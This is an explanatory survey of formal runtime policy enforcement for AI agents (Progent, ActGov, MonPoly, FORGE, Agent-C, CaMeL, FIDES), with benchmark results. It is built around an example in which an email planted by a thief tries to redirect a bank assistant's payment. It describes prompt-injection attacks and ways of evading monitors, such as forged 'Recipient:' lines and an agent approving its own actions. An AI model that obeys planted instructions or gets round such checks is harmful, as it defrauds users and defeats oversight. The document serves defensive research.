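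Cedar lets administrators put teams inside other teams. A naive translation would allow cases where team A is inside team B and B is inside A, so the solver would report counterexamples that no real organisation could produce. To make the analysis complete, the compiler adds conditions that rule these cases out. On the rules of three example applications, including a shared to-do list, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The bank would do this when it changes its rules, so much longer times would be acceptable.

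*AutoCedar* (2026) points out that people can write many requirements as Cedar policies. The bank could write R1 as an upper limit, a policy that permits everything R1 allows, and have the solver check that its real policy permits nothing more.

A policy can pass all these checks and still be unworkable. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a rule that required customers to log in before any other action. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that the agent needed to log them in, so no conversation could get started. Yu and colleagues find such deadlocks without a solver, using simple checks of each rule against the tool descriptions.

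### Permissions that change during a task

A fixed policy has to cover every task the agent may perform, so it usually permits more than any one task needs. In Progent, a language model writes a new policy for each user request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. Letting the model approve its own changes would be risky, because an injected instruction might cause it to grant new permissions.

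Progent uses an SMT solver to compare the old policy P with the new policy P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change is a narrowing when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore never grows without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

Suppose the current policy allows transfers only to the plumber's account, and a planted email causes the model to propose a policy that allows transfers only to the thief's account. The new policy still allows only one payee, but it allows a call that the old one blocked, so the solver classifies the change as an expansion.

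The order of events matters, though. If the user says only "pay the plumber's bill", the first policy may have to allow any payee, because nobody has looked up the account yet. The email may then lead the model to propose a policy that allows only the thief's account. Because this narrows the first policy, Progent applies it automatically and then blocks the payment to the plumber, even though the guarantee still holds.

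Shi and colleagues tested Progent on the AgentDojo benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. Without a defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. With Progent, 1.0% did, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it had without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

Most of the benefit on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything an attacker could control. That policy alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. In the main test, Progent approved all expansions automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so reviewing them would not take much of a user's time.

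### Solving before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver on a whole policy for agents but keeps it out of the running system. ActGov describes each call with a fixed set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. One record might show whether the task permits the tool, another whether an approval is still outstanding, and a third where an argument came from. Ordinary code computes the first two, and a language model fills in the third because it requires reading text.

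ActGov's rules have three layers. Task permissions specify the tools and resources the user's request needs. Hard invariants apply to every task, such as a ban on outgoing network actions that derive from injected content. Procedural obligations add a precondition in doubtful cases, such as user approval when an argument's origin is unclear. ActGov allows a call only if it falls within the task permissions and breaks none of the other rules.

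A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. The Z3 solver then checks each security requirement A with the query

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

In each query, the solver looks for a possible set of records r for which the policy gives a verdict v that breaks the requirement. If it finds one, it returns it and the model revises the rules. Once every query is unsatisfiable and an administrator has approved the rules, ActGov freezes them. At run time, it only fills in the records and looks up the verdict. *FAVA* (2026) instead runs the solver during the session, on a graph of the data and events so far, and checks the graph again whenever something new happens.

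Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These are the results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: successful attacks | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: successful attacks |
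|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |

ActGov stopped nearly all attacks with all four models tested. On AgentDyn it kept far more of the agent's usefulness than Progent did, but on AgentDojo with this model Progent kept slightly more. The agents resisted most attacks even without a defence, so the room for improvement was small.

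The comparison also favours ActGov because its rules were developed from half of the test cases in each benchmark, over ten rounds of revision with human review. Each case combines a user's task with an attacker's goal, so the same task or goal could appear in both halves. When Zhang and colleagues used rules from AgentDojo on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A bank that added a new line of business could see similar results until it revised its rules.

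Zhang and colleagues describe an unsatisfiable result as a mathematical guarantee that the policies preserve the security requirements. This is true of the rules as applied to the records, but the records can be wrong. If a thief emails the agent a payee's account and the language model wrongly records that it came from the user, the rules will allow the payment, which is the correct verdict for the false record.

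### Duties, waivers and priorities

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, argue that policies need more than permissions and prohibitions. Organisations also impose duties that follow from a permitted action, waive those duties in certain cases, and decide which authority's rule takes precedence when two conflict. Their prototype, AgenticRei, can express all of these.

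One example is an agent that makes payments. A rule prohibits it from making high-value transactions by itself. Approval from a named treasury authority creates a permission, and a separate rule gives that permission priority over the prohibition. The payment then creates an obligation to file a report with the US financial crime authority within 15 days, but a "dispensation" waives the report if the other party belongs to an exempt class.

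For conflicts, Joshi and colleagues are only partly right that most such rules are beyond current production engines. In Cedar a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, but its author can write an exception into it, as in "forbid high-value payments unless treasury has approved". AgenticRei keeps the priority as a separate rule that an auditor can inspect and a higher authority can control. This helps when several departments write rules, but a mistaken priority can override a prohibition, which is impossible in Cedar.

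The case for AgenticRei over Cedar is stronger on duties, because Cedar cannot express that a payment creates an obligation to do something later, such as filing a report. But AgenticRei cannot force the agent to file the report. It adds the obligation to the tool's result as text, records the deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it. Basin and colleagues identified this problem with deadlines, which pass without any action that a monitor could block. If the report is essential, the bank could require it before the payment or have ordinary software file it.

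AgenticRei took less than 10 milliseconds per decision on a single machine. Joshi and colleagues did not test it against attacks or measure task completion, and the prototype only simulates credential checks. They also acknowledge that their language lacks static analysis, which is a serious gap because priorities and waivers make it harder to predict what a set of rules allows.

### Two transfers that look the same

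All these languages share a limit that better syntax cannot remove. If the verdict depends only on the pending call, it must be the same whether the customer asked the assistant to make the payment or the payee planted the instruction in an email. The bank can only allow both payments or block both. Adding the customer's identity doesn't help, because it is the same in both cases.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Yu and colleagues tested Progent's automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B. Compared with no defence, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%, but it also reduced the task completion rate when there was no attack from 79.2% to 62.5%. The exact figures warrant some caution because Yu and colleagues built a competing system and used only 16 banking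 tasks.

In their analysis, 12 of the 16 attacks that got past Progent occurred in two tasks: paying a bill "like last month" and paying a bill stored in a file. The other four occurred when the agent was asked to refund somebody in the transaction history. None of these requests names the recipient's account, so a policy written from the request has to allow any payee, including the attacker's account.

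Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history, a rule close to R2. In the same four tasks, it refused all 37 attempts to pay the attacker. It also refused the genuine payment of the bill in the file, because that account number appeared nowhere else. In 8 of 288 attacked sessions across the banking tasks, the agent made the injected payment, which the rule allows because the recipient was already in the transaction history.

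## How are rules about earlier events in a session checked?

Some rules depend on earlier events in the session, so the monitor must keep a record of them and check each pending call against it. Developers can write these rules in a temporal logic, whose formulas describe the order and timing of events, or as a logic program that searches a graph of events. Either way, the verdict can be wrong if the record is wrong, and an attacker may be able to add false entries to it.

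### Harm that no single call shows

Deleting a file is routine if the user has approved it, but without approval the same call may destroy a month's work. The 483 recorded attacks on agents in the STAC benchmark exploit this dependence on earlier events. Each attack is a chain of calls that look harmless until the last one, and STAC reports that such attacks succeed more than 90% of the time.

Sometimes even the last call looks harmless on its own. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations for an army. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo list so that a free-text note mentions ammunition, and sends the aircraft across. A marked aircraft may cross the line, and an aircraft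 may carry ammunition, but a marked aircraft that crosses with ammunition misuses the medical emblem. To refuse the crossing, a monitor needs a record of both the marking and the note.

### Temporal logic, one operator at a time

A temporal formula is true or false at each step of a trace. Past-time temporal logic has four main operators, where φ and ψ stand for any statements about a step:

| Operator | True at a step if | Example |
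|---|---|---|
| ● φ ("previous") | φ was true at the step before | The customer confirmed immediately before this call |
| ◆ φ ("once") | φ is true now or was true at some earlier step | The customer has logged in |
| ■ φ ("historically") | φ is true now and was true at every earlier step | The agent has never opened an attachment |
| φ S ψ ("since") | ψ was true at some step, and φ has been true at every step after it | The customer has not logged out since logging in |

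These operators can say that some lookup happened, but R2 requires a lookup that returned this particular payee. First-order temporal logic adds data to events, along with the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The metric version also adds time limits, so that ◆[0,24] φ means "φ was true at some point in the last 24 hours". The full language is called metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL. In MFOTL, R2 is

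□ ∀p. (send_money(p) → ◆ returned(p)).

The box means "at every step", the arrow means "implies", and returned(p) is true at any step where a lookup returns account p. R2 is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it by blocking the call that would break it.

In practice, the monitor searches for violations. At each step it lists every payee p for which

send_money(p) ∧ ¬◆ returned(p)

is true. The first half of the formula keeps the list finite. Without it, the monitor would have to list every account in the world that no lookup has returned. MonPoly, an established monitor for MFOTL, can check for this problem before it runs a formula.

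The monitor doesn't have to reread the trace at each step. "Once returned(p)" is true now exactly when returned(p) is true now or "once returned(p)" was true at the previous step. The monitor therefore needs only the set of accounts returned so far, like the automaton for R2. The legitimate and the attacked session differ only at the third step:

| Step | Event | Stored accounts | Violating payees |
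|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_inbox returns an email | none | none |
| 2 | get_transactions returns the plumber's account | plumber | none |
| 3 (legitimate session) | send_money(plumber) | plumber | none |
| 3 (attacked session) | send_money(thief) | plumber | thief |

For a rule with a time limit, the monitor also stores when each account last appeared. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that data may leave the organisation only if somebody consented in the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after the consent and flagged an identical one after 48 hours. MonPoly can also count events, and it flagged the third operation of a device within six hours. A bank could use the same kind of rule to require confirmation for a third transfer within an hour, which would make it harder to avoid R1 by splitting a payment. The researchers wrote the test logs themselves, so they show what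 the language can express but not how often such violations happen.

A programmer could implement all of these rules in ordinary code, but MFOTL expresses each rule in a line or two with an exact meaning. One general monitor evaluates them all, so nobody has to review new bookkeeping code for each application.

### Replaying recorded attacks through MonPoly

To test how well such rules detect attacks on agents, Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly. From AgentDojo, they used the runs of OpenAI's GPT-4o without a defence. Of these runs, 6,680 contained an attack, which succeeded in 1,931 cases, and 123 contained no attack. They also used all of STAC and the 571 records of R-Judge, a benchmark of safe and unsafe agent behaviour.

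Tool calls were first converted into general events by looking for keywords in the tools' names, so that "delete" or "cancel" marks a destructive action. Five generic rules were then applied, each requiring approval before one class of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting or device. One STAC chain consists of a database search, a read, a call named confirm_for_deletion and a deletion. MonPoly raises no alarm, because the confirmation counts as approval and comes before the deletion. In another chain, the agent exports data without any approval, and MonPoly flags it.

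| Recorded runs | Flagged by at least one generic rule |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Unsafe R-Judge records | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe R-Judge records | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

Two other monitors also flagged 347 STAC chains. One was VeriMon, whose algorithm has a machine-checked proof of correctness. A bug in MonPoly is therefore unlikely to explain the figure, though any mistake in converting the tool names would affect all the monitors. The detection rate on R-Judge is low because the harm in most of its unsafe records lies in what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information, which no rule about the order of calls can detect.

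A monitor that interrupts 29.3% of honest runs might help choose which sessions a person should review, but few organisations would let it block calls. The problem is worst in banking, where the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of honest runs, because the attacker and the customer both want the agent to make a payment.

All of these tests replayed sessions offline rather than blocking calls live, so the percentages show only where a rule would have raised an alarm. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call. Some of those early alarms may concern a payment or an email that the user wanted, so the figure may overstate how many attacks the rules could prevent.

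### Why the generic rules reduced to a list of risky actions

None of the AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, so a rule against payments without earlier approval flags every payment. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have given the same verdicts.

The user in AgentDojo speaks only once, to state the task, so better logging would not add any later approvals. STAC's users speak more often, but only 3 of its 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. In τ-bench, where the agent talks with a customer, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations contain an explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it could not be used to measure detection. None of the three attack benchmarks records real times, so they cannot be used to test time limits.

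Classifying tools by their names also caused errors. The list of approval words originally included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also appears in "slack", so inviting somebody to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. The figures above come from the corrected list, which classified 47 of 54 hand-labelled tools correctly. With other reasonable classifications, the detection rate on AgentDojo ranged from 69.0% to 79.9%, and the share of honest runs flagged ranged from 26.0% to 43.9%. A bank with three tools can avoid this problem by classifying them by hand, but a general-purpose agent with hundreds of tools would face it.

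A more specific rule did better where the trace did contain useful history. One payment rule, close to R2, flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared as a recipient or sender in earlier account data. Replacing the generic payment rule with this one in GPT-4o's banking runs reduced the share of honest runs flagged from 44.0% to 24.0%, and detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails, which flags only recipients missing from the user's contacts, reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

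The improvement in banking was measured on only 25 honest runs, of which the generic rule flagged 11 and the payee rule 6, a drop of 20 percentage points. Across all the models in AgentDojo's records, the payee rule removed the alarm in 75 of 700 honest banking runs, or about 11 percentage points. This estimate is more reliable and about half as large. The payee rule flags only transfers that the generic rule also flags, so it could not have changed any verdict in the wrong direction, a result the researchers stress.

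### False entries in the history

The payee rule relies on the monitor's record of known accounts, and an attacker can add to that record. In the study, an account counted as known if it had appeared in earlier text after the word "recipient" or "sender". Kekatos and colleagues took the 403 attacked banking runs that the rule had flagged and added one line to each, giving the attacker's account in this format. The rule then missed 94.0% of them. The same method made the email rule miss 99.0% of 203 runs it had flagged. Mentioning the account in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the monitor matched only the fixed format.

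The thief in the plumber example would therefore only need to include a line in the email with "Recipient:" and his account number. That line would satisfy the monitor even if it didn't deceive the model. Accepting accounts only from tool results wouldn't prevent this, because emails are also tool results, returned by read_inbox.

The repair is to accept an account only if it came in the answer to a lookup that the agent itself issued:

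known(p) ↔ ∃t. ◆ (lookup(t) ∧ ○ result(t, p)).

Here t identifies a particular lookup, and ○ means "at the next step". A planted line is not the result of any lookup, so it no longer makes an account known. With this definition, none of the planted lines changed a verdict, and the rules flagged as many attacks and as many honest runs as before. The original and repaired rules perform identically when nobody attacks the monitor, so an ordinary benchmark score would not show which one a bank is using.

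The researchers tested the repair only against planted lines. It would not stop an attacker who can forge a lookup or who controls the tool that answers it. The bank would have two further gaps to close:

- Transaction records include payment references, which other people write. The monitor has to read the account field itself and ignore anything in a reference that looks like one.
- If senders count as known, a thief can pay the customer a penny and then appear in a perfectly genuine lookup. The bank should count only accounts that the customer has paid before.

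Kekatos and colleagues propose three more conditions: a trusted contact must predate the session, an approval must name the exact payee and amount, and a new payee must require explicit confirmation. They could not test these because the benchmarks lack the necessary information. They therefore propose that harnesses and benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. For the bank, the fields might contain the following:

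| Field | Example for a transfer |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 10:42:07 |
| session_id | The customer's current session |
| actor | The assistant, as opposed to the customer |
| tool | send_money |
| action | Payment |
| object | The invoice that the payment settles |
| recipient | The plumber's account |
| source | The lookup that returned the account |
| approval_id | The customer's confirmation of this payment |
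| state_before | The balance before the transfer |
| state_after | The balance after the transfer |
| trust_domain | The bank's own records, as opposed to incoming mail |

A harness has most of this information when it makes the call, so recording it takes little extra work. The source field is the hardest to fill in. The monitor can confirm that a lookup returned the same number, which is enough for R2 but not for R3.

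### Rules over a graph of events

A trace puts all events in one order, but an earlier event need not have influenced a later one. If two agents work in parallel, an email that one reads at 10:01 may not have affected a payment that the other makes at 10:02. FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), therefore records a session as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge connects two events if the later one may depend on the earlier one. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, called the system the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems.

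FORGE's policies are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. A Datalog rule has the form "conclusion :- conditions", and the conclusion holds if all the conditions do. The following rules apply R2 to a team of agents in which one may look up an account and another may pay it:

```
Earlier(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, e).
Earlier(a, e) :- DependsOn(a, m), Earlier(m, e).
Backed(a)     :- Transfer(a, p), Earlier(a, e), LookupResult(e, p).
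Deny(a)       :- Transfer(a, p), not Backed(a).
```

Suppose e1 is a lookup result containing the plumber's account, e2 is a message that the first agent wrote after reading it, and e3 is the second agent's attempt to pay the thief. The monitor starts with four facts:

```
LookupResult(e1, "plumber").
DependsOn(e2, e1).
DependsOn(e3, e2).
Transfer(e3, "thief").
```

It then derives everything that follows from them:

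1. The first rule gives Earlier(e2, e1) and Earlier(e3, e2).
2. The second rule combines DependsOn(e3, e2) with Earlier(e2, e1) and gives Earlier(e3, e1). Applying the first two rules again yields nothing new.
3. The third rule needs a lookup result that contains "thief". There is none, so the monitor cannot derive Backed(e3).
4. Datalog treats whatever it cannot derive as false. The fourth rule therefore gives Deny(e3), and FORGE blocks the payment.

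If the second agent tries to pay the plumber, the third step succeeds and the monitor does not derive Deny(e3). FORGE then lets the call through if another rule allows it, and otherwise applies the bank's chosen default. The engine has to finish deriving "Backed" before it applies "not Backed". FORGE accepts only policies whose rules can be ordered this way, which guarantees that the evaluation ends with a single result.

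The second rule refers to itself, so it can follow a chain of messages of any length. But in a session with one agent the graph adds little, because FORGE assumes that each message from a model depends on everything in the model's input. That does no harm to R2, which only needs a matching lookup somewhere in the past. For R3 it would mean that once the assistant has read an email, every later payment counts as possibly influenced by it. (Tracking labels on individual values, the subject of the next section, can be more precise.)

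FORGE intercepts calls by wrapping the functions that common agent toolkits use to run tools, and two popular libraries for web requests. *Securing AI agents*, a blog post by FORGE's developers (sasylabs), explains this choice by pointing out that if programmers copy a check by hand to every place where an agent can act, a place added later can silently bypass the rule. Code that opens a raw network connection still bypasses FORGE.

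### What FORGE achieved

Unlike the MonPoly study, the FORGE tests used live agents, and FORGE could block their calls. In the simplest test, a document contained instructions for an agent to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only safeguard was a prompt against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With FORGE it never sent them, and it still completed the honest version of the task every time. Another test used a team of agents that had to obtain approval before querying a US drug database. They made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, because each refusal included instructions for getting approval. They reached the correct medical conclusion in all 15 trials either way.

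Palumbo and colleagues tested three models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. On the shop tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. These scores may understate the benefit, because τ²-bench does not check every rule. In 17 shop runs without FORGE, agents looked up product data before identifying the customer, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those runs still received full marks. FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond.

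For the February version, *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that compliance rose from 48% to 93%, with no violations in the runs that the system monitored. The compliance figure must measure more than the absence of violations, since it would otherwise be 100%. Perhaps it also depends on whether the agent finished the task.

The AgentDojo results are closest to the bank's situation. In these tests, FORGE applied a policy similar to R2, which checks whether the user asked for an action and whether its destination appears in the request or in trusted records. The agent was GPT-4o. In all these runs, the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

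| Additional defence | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| AgentDojo's filter, which picks permitted tools from the request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE | 62.5% | 0.9% |

AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful because the agent attempted the attacker's calls, even if FORGE blocked them. If these blocked attacks are counted as failures, 0.2% of attacks succeeded against FORGE. Those attacks targeted the agent's final answer to the user, which is text and did not pass through the monitor. But the agent completed about a quarter fewer tasks with FORGE. A bank might accept that drop for payments, though probably not for answering questions about a balance.

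Datalog as FORGE uses it has no built-in way to express time, so a limit such as "within 24 hours" requires tracking timestamps manually. Palumbo and colleagues suggest borrowing operators from MFOTL. They also propose letting facts be uncertain, as when a classifier is 80% sure that an email contains an instruction. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) develops this idea by attaching probabilities to the basic facts and carrying them through the derivation to the conclusion.

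### Checking a call while the model writes it

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, build the check into the generation of the call. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language with predicates such as Before and After. R2 would look roughly like this:

```
before(send_money(payee=p), True,
       f:get_transactions(), contains(output(f), p))
```

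The rule requires that before any payment to p, the agent has called get_transactions and received an output containing p. This version has the weakness described above, because a thief's account number in a payment reference would satisfy it. But Agent-C's rules can also query an application's current data through read-only functions that the tool's developer supplies. The bank could provide a function that reports whether the customer has paid an account before. The rule would then no longer depend on the session's history, and no email could falsify the answer.

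After the model writes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation of the session would comply with the rules. If one exists, the call goes ahead. If not, and the model's weights are public, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write a different one from that point. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to send their models the whole input again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C gives the model an error message.

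Because the solver checks possible continuations, the rules can also refer to the future. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, the agent may open a file as long as it can still close it. If the agent tries to finish with a file open, Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error, but it cannot make the agent close the file. Kamath and colleagues prove that every session that ends normally complies with the rules.

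On τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with only a written policy complied in 93.0% of shop tasks and 70.0% of airline tasks. With Agent-C it complied in all of them, as the proof predicts. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 76.5% to 80.5% for the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. Part of this gain may come from how completion was defined, since a task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. In a further 17 shop tasks, a malicious customer pushed the agent to break the rules. The customer achieved the harmful goal in 29.4% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it.

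Some of τ-bench's rules require the customer's confirmation. To get confirmations into the trace, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named action_confirmed, which only records that the customer agreed. Like an argument named "confirmed", this record is unreliable because the agent itself makes it.

### Combining monitors for place, time and text

Datalog can follow a chain of connections of any length, but Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues show that no single MFOTL formula can express, for networks of every size, that some chain leads from one point to another. This matters for rules about where data may travel. If an agent opens a channel from a hospital's server to a partner's, a patient record may now be able to reach a forbidden place, even though nobody has moved it yet.

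They therefore use three monitors. One checks place by searching a map of locations and data channels, one checks order and timing using MFOTL, and one checks the meaning of text. Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated, or violated. The most severe of the three verdicts applies. A verdict that rests on a heuristic can only be "presumably satisfied" or "presumably violated", and the organisation decides whether a presumed violation blocks the call or is referred to a person.

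In simulated medical evacuations, each monitor alone let seven of nine attacks succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three together stopped every attack if presumed violations also blocked the call. However, the researchers designed the attacks around their own rules, which they acknowledge makes the result look better. Their text monitor also only checks for a list of suspicious words, so an attacker can evade it by paraphrasing.

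A further test shows what happens after a refusal, which offline replay cannot show. In 400 simulated missions, a simple scripted planner that had no information about the rules had to deliver a patient's record. The monitors reduced the share of missions in which it broke a rule from 77.0% to zero, and the share in which it delivered the record from 100% to 85.0%. After a refusal, the planner delivered the record in a permitted way in 80.5% of cases. In the rest, no permitted destination was within reach.

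The researchers then attacked their own system and found two flaws. Three tools could place a record without passing the location check, so an agent could copy the record to a forbidden server. The agent could also call the functions that grant approvals, so it could satisfy the timing rule by approving its own release of a record. They fixed the first flaw by adding a test that tries every tool that can place a record. For the second, the monitor now records who issued each approval and ignores any from the agent. Agent-C's confirmation tool would need the same restriction, and so would R1 if the bank ever let the assistant report that a customer had said yes.

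## How are rules about where data came from enforced?

R3 forbids the text of an email from determining the payee. A monitor can enforce this rule if every value in the session carries a label showing whether untrusted text could have influenced it. This technique is called information flow control. In published tests, it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but it also kept agents from finishing many ordinary tasks.

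### Labels and how they combine

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out the rules that today's systems for agents still follow. Every value has a label, and the relation ⊑ ("may flow to") orders the labels. Two labels are enough for trust: T (trusted) and U (untrusted), with T ⊑ U. So the agent may copy a trusted account number into an untrusted note, but it may not use untrusted text where the policy requires a trusted value.

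When a program combines two values, the result gets the lowest label to which both may flow, called the join and written ⊔:

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U.

A result computed from any untrusted input is itself untrusted. Without this rule, as Denning points out, a program could get around a ban on copying a value by adding zero to it.

Labels for secrecy work the same way. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) label each value with the set of people who may read it, and the join of two labels keeps only the people in both sets. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The bank could use such labels to stop the assistant from forwarding a customer's transaction history to a stranger, which R1 to R3 do not prevent.

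R3 concerns only trust. In terms of labels, the monitor allows send_money(p, a) only if

label(decision to call) ⊔ label(p) = T.

The decision has to be trusted too, because an email could otherwise determine the payee by choosing between two trusted accounts. The amount may be untrusted, since R3 doesn't mention it.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber, and the plumber's email contains an invoice for 180 and a planted line with "new bank details".

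| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user | T |
| The email's text | read_inbox | U |
| 180 | The email | U |
| The "new" account | The email | U |
| The plumber's account | The recipient field in get_transactions | T |
| A payment note | The request and the invoice number | T ⊔ U = U |

If the assistant tries to pay the "new" account, the payee's label is U and the monitor blocks the call. The monitor blocks it even if the user has paid the thief before, which R2 would accept, because this copy of the account number came from the email.

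### The guarantee these labels are meant to give

The aim is noninterference, the hyperproperty described earlier. It means that secrets don't affect public outputs (secrecy) and that the contents of the emails don't affect trusted results (trust). Labels enforce a stricter condition that a monitor can check on each run.

Language models add a difficulty, because their output can vary even when the input does not. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, therefore compare probabilities. Let μ and ν give the probability of each trusted result q under two different emails. Their version of noninterference implies

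½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (d(μ) + d(ν)),

where d is the probability that the session never finishes. If every session finishes, the right-hand side is zero and the email has no effect on the trusted results. If 2% of sessions fail to finish with one email and 4% with the other, the distance between μ and ν is at most 3%.

### Why everything soon becomes untrusted

Nobody can say with certainty which part of a language model's input shaped its output, so the safe assumption is that everything the model writes carries the join of the labels on everything it has read. Under that assumption, R3 amounts to the earlier ban on send_money after read_inbox, which also blocks payments to accounts from the lookup.

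In *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) described the same problem in ordinary programs, called label creep, and judged that it made run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. With a monitor enforcing the labels, the agent completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, down from 98.8%.

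One remedy is to identify which messages influenced the model's response and regenerate the response from those alone. If the model still picks the plumber's account after the email is removed, the new call depends only on trusted text. Costa and colleagues mention this approach but do not test it. CaMeL and FIDES, the best-known systems, instead keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions.

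### Planning before reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so it cannot act on instructions planted there.

If the planner asks the quarantined model for the plumber's account number, the planted line can still make it answer with the thief's. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, closes this gap by labelling each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds temporal logic to CaMeL, describes the original design. The planner reads only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the arguments and their records and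 allows or denies the call.

For the plumber, the program might look like this:

```
emails = read_inbox()
amount = ask_quarantined("What is the plumber's total?", emails)
payee  = find_recipient(get_transactions(), "plumber")
send_money(payee, amount)
```

The amount is untrusted, but the payee and the decision to pay are trusted because the planner wrote the program before anyone opened the email, so R3 allows the call. If the third line got the account from the quarantined model instead, the payee would be untrusted. CaMeL could then block the payment or, as TechSpot reports, ask the user to confirm it.

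### Hiding values behind variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner work step by step. When a tool returns a value that would make the planner's context less trusted, FIDES stores the value and gives the planner only a variable name. In a list of transactions, the planner might receive the dates, amounts and recipients, but "#get_transactions_0.subject" in place of a payment reference that somebody else wrote. If the planner passes the variable to another tool, FIDES fills in the value, with its own label, and checks the call.

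Sometimes the planner has to know what a variable contains. It can open the variable, which makes its context untrusted, or put a question to a quarantined model whose answer goes into a new variable. FIDES can also restrict the form of the answer and record the form in the label, in the order

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A bank could then let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text influence an action, because a single bit cannot hold an account number or an instruction. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed them. In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its toolkit for building agents (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

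### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

These are the AgentDojo results of Costa and colleagues with GPT-4o. The last four columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
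| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

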